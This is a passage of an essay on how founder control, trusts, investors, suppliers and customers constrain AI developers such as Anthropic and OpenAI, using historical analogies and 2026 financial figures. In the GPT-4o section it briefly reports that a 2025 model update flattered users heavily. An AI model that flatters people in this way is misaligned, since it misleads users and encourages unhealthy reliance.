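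Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4. This helps to explain why investors keep agreeing to founder control. It doesn't prove that founder control makes companies better, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

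Anthropic's founders' share is most like the one at Palantir, a data-analysis company, as the title of The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* suggests. Palantir's three founders keep just under half the votes even if they sell most of their stock, whereas a founder under the ten-vote system loses control after selling enough shares.

Supervoting shares free founders from investors' control but don't bind the founders themselves. This helps safety if the founders are more cautious than the market and hurts it if they aren't. Zuckerberg can spend heavily on a project that investors dislike, and Anthropic's founders could hold back a model that investors wanted them to sell. In both cases the public depends on the founders' good judgement, which Pettit would compare to being ruled by a kind master.

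Anthropic differs from Meta and SpaceX in two useful ways. Its founders can't choose a majority of the board, and no single founder controls the F share. Amodei needs three of his co-founders to agree, whereas Zuckerberg can decide alone. Amodei and his co-founders have worked together for years and will probably agree on most things, so this is a modest restraint. It would matter most if one of them changed a great deal.

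### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Investors reasonably worry that any guardian, because it controls a company without owning any of it, could spend their money on its own idea of the mission. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the American ice-cream maker.

Unilever, a consumer-goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000. The founders were known for their politics, which they feared a multinational would drop. The merger agreement therefore created an independent board to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed only a minority of its members, and the board chose its own successors. Unilever kept responsibility for finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive.

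For two decades the arrangement caused little trouble for Unilever's shareholders. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states had laws against boycotts of Israel, and some, including Arizona and New Jersey, moved to sell their pension funds' investments in Unilever. The board of a small subsidiary had created a political and financial problem for the whole group, but the board's members faced almost none of the consequences.

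In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream throughout the territory. The independent board sued, failed to get an emergency order to stop the sale, and settled that December. It sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it on Gaza. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. Unilever then spun off its ice-cream division as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed term limits that forced out the board's long-serving chair, Anuradha Mittal.

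The history supports both investors' fear that a guardian will be too strong and the opposite fear that it will be too weak. In 2021, a guardian that investors couldn't dismiss hurt them over a matter unrelated to their reasons for buying the company. Afterwards, Unilever, which controlled the money, the contracts and the chief executive, got its way on almost everything that mattered. The independent board could not make the company do what it wanted, despite having a clear mission and a written agreement.

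The stakes are much larger at an AI company. Before Anthropic's listing, Reuters reported an expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If the trust's directors held back a model and the share price fell by 10 per cent, investors would lose about $150 billion and the trustees would lose nothing. In a similar fall at OpenAI, the Foundation would bear about a quarter of the total loss. Investors who foresee this will want some way to remove a reckless trust or foundation, or will pay less for the shares.

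But a power to remove reckless overseers can also be used against responsible ones. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this objection to the terms that applied before the listing. If a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite the trust without its consent, the trust could restrain them only when they didn't object strongly enough to change it. Stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough could also enforce the trust agreement, so investors had a good deal of power both to uphold the trust and to change it.

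A supermajority requirement offers some protection, because a guardian needs only a minority of shareholders on its side. But shareholders are most likely to unite against a guardian when it threatens to cost them all a lot of money, which is also when the public most needs it to stand firm.

Mowshowitz reads the new terms as making the trust safer from investors but not from management. Investors may still be fairly comfortable, because most employees own valuable equity and would probably vote against the trust if it were about to destroy that value. This is the superstakeholder problem again, since the people who could rescue the trust would have a large financial reason not to.

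### Can a guardian be safe for investors and still stop them?

Investors fear a guardian mostly because its powers are broad. Ben & Jerry's board could apply its idea of a social mission to almost any question, and nobody in 2000 could have predicted which question it would choose. Investors can more easily price the risk of a power that covers only severe dangers. Airlines, for example, raise money even though regulators can ground their aircraft, partly because investors know roughly what sort of defect would lead to a grounding.

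A guardian could therefore have a narrow power that is very hard to take away. It might be able to stop a release or an internal deployment for a fixed time on safety grounds, after publishing its reasons. It would have no say over prices, politics or which customers to serve. Investors would still lose money when it acted, but they'd have much less reason to fear that it would use the company to promote causes they never agreed to support.

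Neither company has quite this arrangement. OpenAI's committee has the right kind of power, but too many of its potential members also run the company. Anthropic's trustees are independent, but they must work through a board, and the founders and employees may be able to overrule them. Anthropic could combine these strengths fairly simply by giving its trust a direct right to pause a dangerous project and requiring the trust's consent to any change in that right.

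The listing is some evidence that investors might accept this, though it is often said that they never would. People who bought Class A shares knew that they could almost never win a vote, yet Zinner reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, above the offer price of $83. But these buyers may have accepted the trust because they expected it never to cost them much. A power to halt Anthropic's most profitable model would test that, and it would be better to find out how much the power lowers the share price before it is needed.

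## Does dependence on outside money bind AI companies as taxes bound kings?

After 1688, Parliament gained a good deal of control over the English Crown because the Crown needed money, even though nobody could outvote the king. The investors in Anthropic's listing can't outvote its founders, but if the English precedent applies, they may still be able to bind the company through its need for capital.

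### How Parliament bound the Crown

The best-known account is North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, usually spent more than they received, so they sold Crown lands and monopolies and forced people to lend to them. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded a renewal. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money.

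North and Weingast explain that a king who expects to borrow again may still mistreat his lenders when he thinks his survival is at stake, usually in a war, because money today then matters far more to him than good credit later. Parliament offered the Stuarts money in return for limits on their power, but they refused and looked for money elsewhere. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* describes how the Crown repeatedly tried to become financially independent of Parliament. In the 1630s, higher customs duties almost allowed Charles I to manage without Parliament.

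After 1688 Parliament closed these escape routes. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it could veto spending and audit the accounts. The king could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. North and Weingast give two reasons why the bargain held. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, so William III had to take the threat of removal seriously. He also badly wanted money for a major war against France, and Parliament voted enough tax revenue to fund it. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

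Economists dispute how much of this the new institutions explain. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper with the same main title, find that lenders kept charging Britain a high risk premium for decades after 1688, and that interest rates moved with wars and political instability. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that veto power reassures lenders only if the political coalition holding it represents their interests.

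Stasavage's objection matters more for AI companies, because it suggests that control over money protects those who have that control. Parliament represented wealthy people. Excise and import duties funded much of the interest on the new loans, and people without a vote also paid these duties whenever they bought the taxed goods.

If AI companies are like the Crown, those that most need outside capital should accept the most control from investors and pay less for that capital in return. Companies with plenty of their own income should be much harder to bind. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising, much as earlier monarchs lived partly off Crown lands. Investors' control should also weaken when a company's leaders believe they are in a race they must not lose, since they will then care less about what investors think of them later.

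### Anthropic's $117 billion

Anthropic ought to be a favourable case for the theory because it has no advertising business to fall back on. Its share offering in November 2026 raised $93.5 billion, and it sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, according to Anthropic (2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold. Its long-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing. That is more than seven times what it just raised, so it will probably need more money, and investors could bargain each time it seeks some.

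But only about $70.7 billion of those commitments fell due in the year after 30 September. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. On these figures, it could pay that year's commitments without raising more money.

Anthropic's revenue is also growing quickly, from $16.3 billion in the first half of the year to about $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. If this continues, customers will cover more of its costs and investors will lose much of their leverage, as Parliament nearly did in the 1630s. If growth stalls, Anthropic will need investors badly, but they will want it to sell more.

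The price of the shares also counts against the analogy. In its amended prospectus of 17 November, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at an estimated price between $70 and $78. It sold 1.1 billion, including a small number from existing holders, at $83 each. Buyers paid more than the company had estimated, even though their votes can't decide the election of any director. Unlike William III, who had to accept Parliament's control to get his money, Anthropic's founders kept control.

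Public investors received a share of any future profits, the right to sell whenever they like, and the information a listed company must publish, but not a deciding vote. Several of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares with no general vote, but their contracts give them more power than most shareholders have.

### Suppliers who are also investors

The seven private buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Amazon, which already had a large stake, didn't take part. Amazon and the first five buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Some of these companies have also promised more money if certain conditions are met. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and Anthropic's later filings set out those conditional promises.

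| Supplier | Further money available | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets and conditions in computing contracts |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion, only for chip rent | Anthropic avoiding certain defaults on its lease |

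Broadcom's terms are the harshest. Its loans would cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion, five-year lease of Google-designed chips. Some defaults could make much of the lease payable at once and limit Anthropic's use of the loans to pay it, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. The loans carry 9 per cent interest, but Rijo found that the rate rises to 13 per cent for loans issued during a "Breach Period".

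Other suppliers can demand payment even if Anthropic doesn't use what it ordered. Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, about $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next seven to ten years. It can normally end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI subsidiary and a direct competitor, is much looser. It covers up to $120.5 billion of computing, at about $3.1 billion a month once everything is running. From early 2027 either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Musk will be able to take a large amount of computing away from Anthropic for almost any reason.

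These conditions give funders real leverage over Anthropic, in some cases more than its trustees have. But nearly all the published conditions reward growth. Google's money depends on revenue, and Amazon's and AMD's depends on computing capacity and chips. If Anthropic kept its best model off the market for six months because of a failed safety test, it would still owe the minimum payments and might also miss a revenue target. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. This combination worries investors because of its effect on profit margins, but it also makes it more expensive for Anthropic to hold back a model for safety reasons.

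The suppliers have their own reasons not to slow Anthropic down. Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, so a default would hurt both companies. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged a further $63 billion to buy Broadcom equipment for Anthropic's use. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced that Broadcom would support the value of the equipment up to the amount of the senior loans. Broadcom carries much of the senior lenders' risk, so they can worry less about how Anthropic behaves.

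At least one supplier has used this power to change what a developer does. In 2023 Microsoft, which was both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it but had no vote on its board, offered to hire OpenAI's whole staff. The offer changed OpenAI's conduct and weakened a check on its chief executive. The evidence is less clear for Anthropic. Zinner warns that the rights in Anthropic's contracts don't show that anyone has used them to put pressure on the company. Such pressure would be hard to detect, since a supplier could apply it in a phone call.

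### The autumn sell-off

Shareholders without useful votes can still sell their shares. When a share price falls, new capital becomes more expensive and employees' stock is worth less. At an ordinary company, a low price also makes a takeover more likely, but Anthropic's founders and trustees could block one.

Investors had plenty of reason to sell AI shares in the autumn of 2026. Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 14 per cent on 20 November, the day after Anthropic began trading. By then it had lost 47.5 per cent since 6 October, and the Nasdaq index had lost 17.9 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) calls the listing a widely watched proxy for investors' faith in AI. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares fall as fears over AI boom dominate* (2026) reports that investors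 were worried about how much companies were spending.

Investors' response to safety news is harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose on 25 November, the day after Axios reported employees' doubts about its unreleased models, while AI infrastructure shares kept falling (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). Anthropic's shares kept rising, and seven daily gains in a row took them to $126 on 4 December, about 50% above the offer price (Al Bayan, 2026, *«أنثروبيك» تهبط بأكثر من 7% مع اتساع الضغوط على أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

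During that run Anthropic announced that it would slow some of its development, partly by waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next. The shares kept rising, but two weeks is a short delay. On 7 December the shares fell by more than 7 per cent during trading. Al Bayan attributes the fall partly to wider doubts about AI shares and partly to remarks by Amodei, who had ruled out a pause by American companies alone but said that a worldwide slowdown could give safety researchers another year or two. The two causes are hard to separate, so a long delay to an important product would be a better test of what investors will tolerate.

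A severe shortage of capital could slow AI more than any safety policy has. It would affect many developers at once, which would partly avoid the problem that no company wants to slow down alone. But it would do the most damage to companies that rely on investors, leaving Google and Meta in a stronger position because they have advertising income. It would also give developers no reason to cut dangerous projects before harmless ones.

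### What a listing brings into the open

Parliament's right to audit the Crown was an important part of the settlement after 1688. Securities law gives investors something similar, because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable investor. Anthropic's first public filing came with 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement, the Broadcom loan and Google's and Amazon's financing terms. Without the listing, outsiders would know very little about these.

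Public disclosures still have large gaps. The law let Anthropic black out the revenue targets tied to Google's money and the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's, so outsiders can't tell how much pressure these terms create. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business relationships, only four of which were named on both sides. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, without naming it in the prospectus.

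Investors also learn much more about a developer's finances than about its models. A strange result in an internal test might matter greatly to the public without clearly affecting profits. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business risk. OpenAI, which hasn't listed, doesn't have to publish even that much.

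### What investors would ask for

Investors and the public both want to avoid scandals, lawsuits and data breaches. A model that helped someone rob a bank, for example, would hurt both the bank's customers and Anthropic's share price. For dangers of this size, shareholders who act in their own interest also tend to protect the public.

Dependence on investors does little to guard against very large dangers, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, and a hurried release has a 99 per cent chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 1 per cent chance of bankrupting it and doing $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. On average, the public loses $100 billion but shareholders gain about $35 billion, so a shareholder who cares only about this investment will want the release.

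Pension funds and index funds are a partial exception. They own small stakes in almost every large company, so they would bear some of the losses if an AI company damaged the rest of the economy. In principle, they should want more caution than a shareholder who owns only Anthropic. But most of their savers would also suffer in ways that don't affect the value of a portfolio, and any fund that monitored Anthropic would pay for the work while the other funds shared the benefit.

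Shareholders of the large technology companies have mostly used resolutions on AI to ask for information. In 2024 about 17 per cent of the votes at both Alphabet and Meta supported reports on AI and misinformation. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of Meta's votes, so more than 40 per cent of the rest must have supported the proposal. About a tenth of the votes at Amazon supported a board committee on AI. At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, about 36 per cent supported a report on how the company obtains training data. All four proposals failed, and they would have been only advisory if they had passed. None asked a company to develop AI more slowly.

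Shareholders' other powers have been shrinking. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, describes how Delaware made it harder to challenge deals that benefit insiders after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies elsewhere. Texas, where Musk moved SpaceX, now lets companies bar shareholders from suing insiders unless the shareholders own a very large amount of stock.

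The main strength of investors and suppliers as a check on AI companies is their independence, since Anthropic can't dismiss its shareholders or rewrite Broadcom's contract alone. They have good information about the company's finances but poor information about safety. Public shareholders have little power over the company, while suppliers have a lot but little motive to use it for restraint. This lack of motive is the most serious problem, because better disclosure or more votes would mainly help investors get what they already want.

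A lender could change this by charging a developer a higher interest rate if it skipped an outside evaluation or used a model internally after the model had failed one. Some companies already borrow at rates that depend on meeting environmental targets, and Broadcom's higher rate shows that Anthropic will accept a penalty for breaking its promises. A four-point increase on $42 billion would cost about $1.7 billion a year. But Broadcom has little reason to ask for a safety term, because it sells more chips when Anthropic grows faster.

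## Can customers leave, and does leaving discipline the company?

As a developer's sales grow, it depends less on investors and more on customers. Anthropic's computing bills are largely fixed, so losing many customers at once would hurt it quickly. Samuel Hammond relied on this threat when he argued that private companies may be easier to trust than governments. The threat works only if customers have a better alternative and the company cares about losing them.

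### Hirschman's railway

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway in the 1960s. The railway was losing freight to trucks, even peanuts that travelled hundreds of miles and should have suited trains, yet it did not improve. Hirschman thought competition from trucks had helped keep the railway bad, although economists usually expect competition to make a bad firm improve. Public money covered the losses, so managers did not fear losing sales, and the shippers who would have complained most loudly had already switched to trucks.

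He saw the same pattern in schools. The parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children from a declining state school to a private one, so the state school loses the people most likely to push for improvement. Voice can therefore weaken when the most alert customers can leave easily.

Like the railway, a developer with plenty of investors' money can lose customers for some time before it has to change. If the users who worry most about safety move from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI hears less about safety from those who stay.

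Hirschman wanted customers to be able to leave. He thought a firm recovers best when some alert customers leave, which warns it that something is wrong, while slower ones stay and keep it funded until it fixes the fault. Loyalty helps because it leads people to complain before they leave. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo used records of American local telephone service and found considerable support for his conjecture about how competition affects complaints, although in their theory competition could increase or reduce them.

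Leaving can also fail to discipline a company when its competitors all have the same fault. Each company gains unhappy customers from its competitors as it loses its own, so none loses enough business to notice. If every frontier developer releases models too quickly, customers who switch between them won't slow any of them down.

### Where consumers, businesses and governments can go

Consumers have several good chatbots to choose from. ChatGPT had half the market until January 2026 and 46 per cent by the end of May, when Google's Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Claude 10.3 per cent. These figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, and were reported in The American Bazaar. They appear to be shares of monthly users, since Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* gives Gemini 662 million monthly users and Claude 245 million, which is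 about the same ratio.

A count of visits gives a very different result. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 61 billion of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots in September. The two estimates come from different firms and months, but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. Many people probably have a second chatbot and seldom open it. Fortune (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that about one AI user in five used more than one app in early 2026.

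Businesses spread their spending more evenly. A survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25 per cent and Google's at about 20 per cent. Many large firms also use several models at once. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025, 37 per cent said they used five or more.

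But a business that uses several suppliers may still not be ready to drop one. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11 per cent of businesses had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier.

Competition has clearly helped lower prices. OpenAI charged developers $30 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $1.25 for the much more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic cut the price of its top Opus model by two-thirds that November. Cheaper chips and better software account for much of the drop, but a company without rivals could have kept more of the savings.

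Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another way to leave. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. A bank that runs one on its own servers doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it, but the bank has to maintain the system itself, and some Western firms and governments won't use Chinese models. These comparisons cover only released models. If Anthropic and OpenAI have far stronger models internally, as their employees told Mills, the gap that matters for power is wider than the one customers see.

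Stanger adds that laptops due in the autumn of 2026 can run a model with 120 billion parameters, which she describes as approaching frontier capability. But she warns that an agent on someone's own machine may still run under permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise.

Governments have the fewest options, because a supplier to a classified network needs special approval. The Pentagon had prepared fairly well for switching suppliers by signing contracts in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. But when President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Claude, he allowed the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

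### What makes switching expensive

Economists use the term lock-in for switching costs so high that customers stay with a supplier they would otherwise leave. Companies can partly control these costs. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reviews earlier research, including a 2002 study of online stockbrokers by Chen and Hitt, who found that switching costs varied substantially between brokers.

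The most obvious loss for a chatbot user who leaves is stored memories and old conversations. Stanger's claim that this accumulated context can't move to a rival is too strong, because ChatGPT lets users download their conversations and Claude can import memories. The way a particular model responds is harder to move, so a new assistant can be a worse writing partner even after reading that the user is writing a novel and hates flattery.

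Businesses face a similar problem with agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Engineers adjust an agent's instructions until it works reliably with one model. Another model may interpret the same instructions differently or make mistakes where nobody is checking, so engineers who switch models have to test everything again.

Companies often have to retest their agents even if they stay with the same supplier. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that ChatGPT dropped GPT-5.1 in March 2026, only four months after its release, though developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period for organisations whose work relies on an older model. Frequent retirements may weaken lock-in, because a company that must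 retest its agents anyway can try a competitor's model at the same time.

Cloud contracts also make switching more expensive. A company that has promised to spend a certain amount with Amazon over three years can often count AI models bought through Amazon towards the total. If it buys them elsewhere, it still owes Amazon the full amount. This ties customers to a cloud provider more than to a developer, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude. Banks and hospitals also need to check how a new supplier handles their data, and employees have to learn what the new model does badly.

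### The cost of moving one agent system

Suppose an insurer pays its current supplier $200,000 a month for agents that handle claims. A rival offers an equally good model for 20 per cent less, which would save $40,000 a month. The insurer expects these costs:

| Cost of moving | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting and retesting agents | 12 workflows, three engineer-weeks each, at $4,000 a week | $144,000 |
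| Running both models | The new model does a quarter of the work for two months alongside the old one | $80,000 |
| Security and legal review | One review | $60,000 |
| Training | 400 employees for three hours each, at $50 an hour | $60,000 |
| Total | | $344,000 |

The insurer would recover the cost of switching in just under nine months. If it also had to write off $300,000 it had promised to spend with the old supplier, it would need about 16 months. By then the old supplier might have cut its price or released a better model, so the insurer could reasonably decide to stay.

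Coding agents may make such moves cheaper. If they did three-quarters of the adjusting and retesting, the total cost, excluding the write-off, would fall to $236,000, and the insurer would recover it in about six months.

The result is much less encouraging if the insurer wants to leave because it thinks its supplier is reckless. If the more careful supplier charges the same as the old one, moving would cost about $364,000, because the overlap would be more expensive, and the insurer would never get the money back. It would spend the equivalent of about 15 per cent of its annual AI bill on a benefit that goes almost entirely to other people. Some firms would do this, but most probably wouldn't.

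### The protests over GPT-4o

ChatGPT's users have changed OpenAI's decisions by complaining. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and it began to flatter people so heavily that many users called it unusable. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, users protested again, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

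OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users as "revolting", partly because they found the newer model cold, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

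Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around February, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the protest. Of the posts that Wu could classify, only 2.3 per cent were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. That is unsurprising under a hashtag for people who wanted to keep the model, so it matters more that 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason said nothing else was an adequate replacement. These people could leave OpenAI easily enough, but no competitor could sell them GPT-4o.

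OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent probably understates how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, and most ChatGPT users don't pay. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch users away from their chosen model during sensitive conversations. Still, the protesters were a small group, and by February OpenAI could lose them without much harm to its business.

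Giving customers everything they asked for would also not necessarily make a company safer. In April users wanted a model that flattered them less, but in August many of them wanted back a model that OpenAI associated with unhealthy emotional reliance and that one of its employees called "insufficiently aligned".

### The boycott of early 2026

The largest test of whether customers would leave came after OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. The Pentagon had just rejected Anthropic because it wouldn't allow certain uses of Claude, and many ChatGPT users objected to OpenAI taking its place.

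On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate, and one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent, according to Lee's (2026) analysis for Sensor Tower, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Claude reached the top of Apple's American App Store, and by Monday it was the most downloaded app across all phones in the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

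These figures make the boycott look larger than it was, because few people delete ChatGPT on a normal day. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and a further 5 per cent on Sunday, which left them only 2 per cent below the level of a week earlier. Daily users worldwide rose by 3 per cent on Monday. ChatGPT's audience on phones was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Sensor Tower (2026) announced that in May ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users.

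Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that the Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. A ChatGPT subscriber on the standard plan paid $240 a year, so losing about 830,000 subscribers for a year would have cost OpenAI as much as the whole contract could bring in. Nobody outside the company knows how many people cancelled.

OpenAI kept the contract but made some concessions. Within days, Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had also been protesting, so the concessions can't be attributed to customers alone.

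*Pathways to AGI* (2026) reads the surge in Claude downloads as a sign that Anthropic's principles and its commercial interests fit together better than critics had assumed. Sales give this some support, since Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28 per cent on 27 February and 25 per cent the next day. But the dispute was unusually easy for customers to follow, because the Pentagon had made a public demand, one company had refused and another had signed. Customers would have nothing so obvious to react to if a developer quietly shortened its safety tests.

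The Pentagon, the customer with the most leverage, used the threat of exit much more forcefully than consumers did, to press Anthropic to remove limits on its models. *Pathways to AGI* explains that it threatened to end Anthropic's federal contracts and to stop companies that worked with the government from working with Anthropic. Anthropic refused and lost government business, which shows that even a very powerful customer can't always get its way.

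### When the supplier leaves

A developer can also drop its customers. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes a popular AI coding tool, less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to buy capacity through other companies and steered its users towards Gemini. Anthropic restored direct access in July, after a different company bought Windsurf.

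Windsurf survived because it had other models to offer. But it had done nothing wrong as a customer, and the notice it received was far too short for the kind of move the insurer was considering. A company that builds its product on one developer's model is therefore in a weak position to criticise that developer publicly.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude to help build competing products. It still allowed OpenAI access to compare models and test their safety. The next month it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Developers may have good reasons to choose their customers, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But customers then have to worry about losing access at least as much as the developer worries about losing their business.

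### Rules that make leaving easier

Stanger wants people to be able to take their accumulated context with them when they switch AI providers, much as they keep a phone number when they change carriers. "A person who can leave is a citizen," she writes, and a person who can't is a subject. Unlike a phone number, which works the same on any network, a chatbot's notes about someone are useful only if the new model can interpret them well.

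The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to let customers switch. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers "data processing services", broadly those that give customers on-demand access to shared computing over a network. Providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. They then normally have 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, they can't charge for switching, even to cover the cost of transferring data.

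A model that customers reach over the internet on shared servers seems to fit the definition, although it doesn't mention AI models. A business could then demand its stored prompts, files and records in a format that other software can read, but not the model or the supplier's trade secrets. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as raw computing power and storage, have to help customers get equivalent results from the service they switch to.

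For the insurer in the example, the Data Act would remove obstacles that the old supplier put in its way, but hardly any of the $344,000. The engineers would still need to retest the agents. The insurer might still owe its $300,000, because the European Commission has said providers can charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

The General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals in Europe a separate right to data portability. This right covers personal data they provided to a company, which should include what they typed into a chatbot. Regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred about someone, so a user may be able to take their messages but not the profile the chatbot built from those messages.

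Both laws help customers bargain over price and service. Neither tells customers whether the company they are moving to is safer.

### Harms that customers can't leave

Hirschman recognised that people can leave an organisation and still be affected by what it does. Parents who move their children to a private school still live among people whom the state school educated. Similarly, someone who cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to Claude remains exposed to any cyberattack or engineered disease that OpenAI's models help to cause. Hirschman thought this could be a reason to stay and complain, since a customer who can't escape the damage may do more good from inside.

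Customers have no influence over a model that a company never sells. If developers keep their strongest systems for internal use, as some of their employees have discussed, customers will have no subscription to cancel or product to review. Customers' approval would also matter less if the models earned money in other ways, such as by trading or by designing products that the developer sells itself.

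Of the four conditions for a binding check, customers best meet independence, although lock-in reduces their independence and a developer can cut off businesses that rely on it. They have strong leverage over prices and fairly strong leverage over how a popular product behaves. Their information about dangers is much poorer, because a model that does their work well looks the same to them whether or not it passed its safety tests. Motive is their most serious weakness, since a customer who leaves over safety bears the full burden of switching and gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

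Large buyers could overcome part of this problem by acting together. Many companies already refuse to buy software from a supplier that hasn't passed an independent security audit called SOC 2. The audit became normal because buyers asked for it, even though American law doesn't generally require it. Banks, hospitals and government departments could likewise refuse to buy a frontier model unless an outside evaluator had tested both it and the developer's stronger internal systems. No single buyer would need to switch, and a developer that refused the testing would lose many customers at once.

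## What can courts make an AI company do?

If a thief uses an AI model to steal a hospital patient's records, the patient can sue the developer, even if she has no subscription to cancel. A court can order even a very powerful company to pay money, hand over documents or stop what it is doing, and the state can seize its assets if it refuses.

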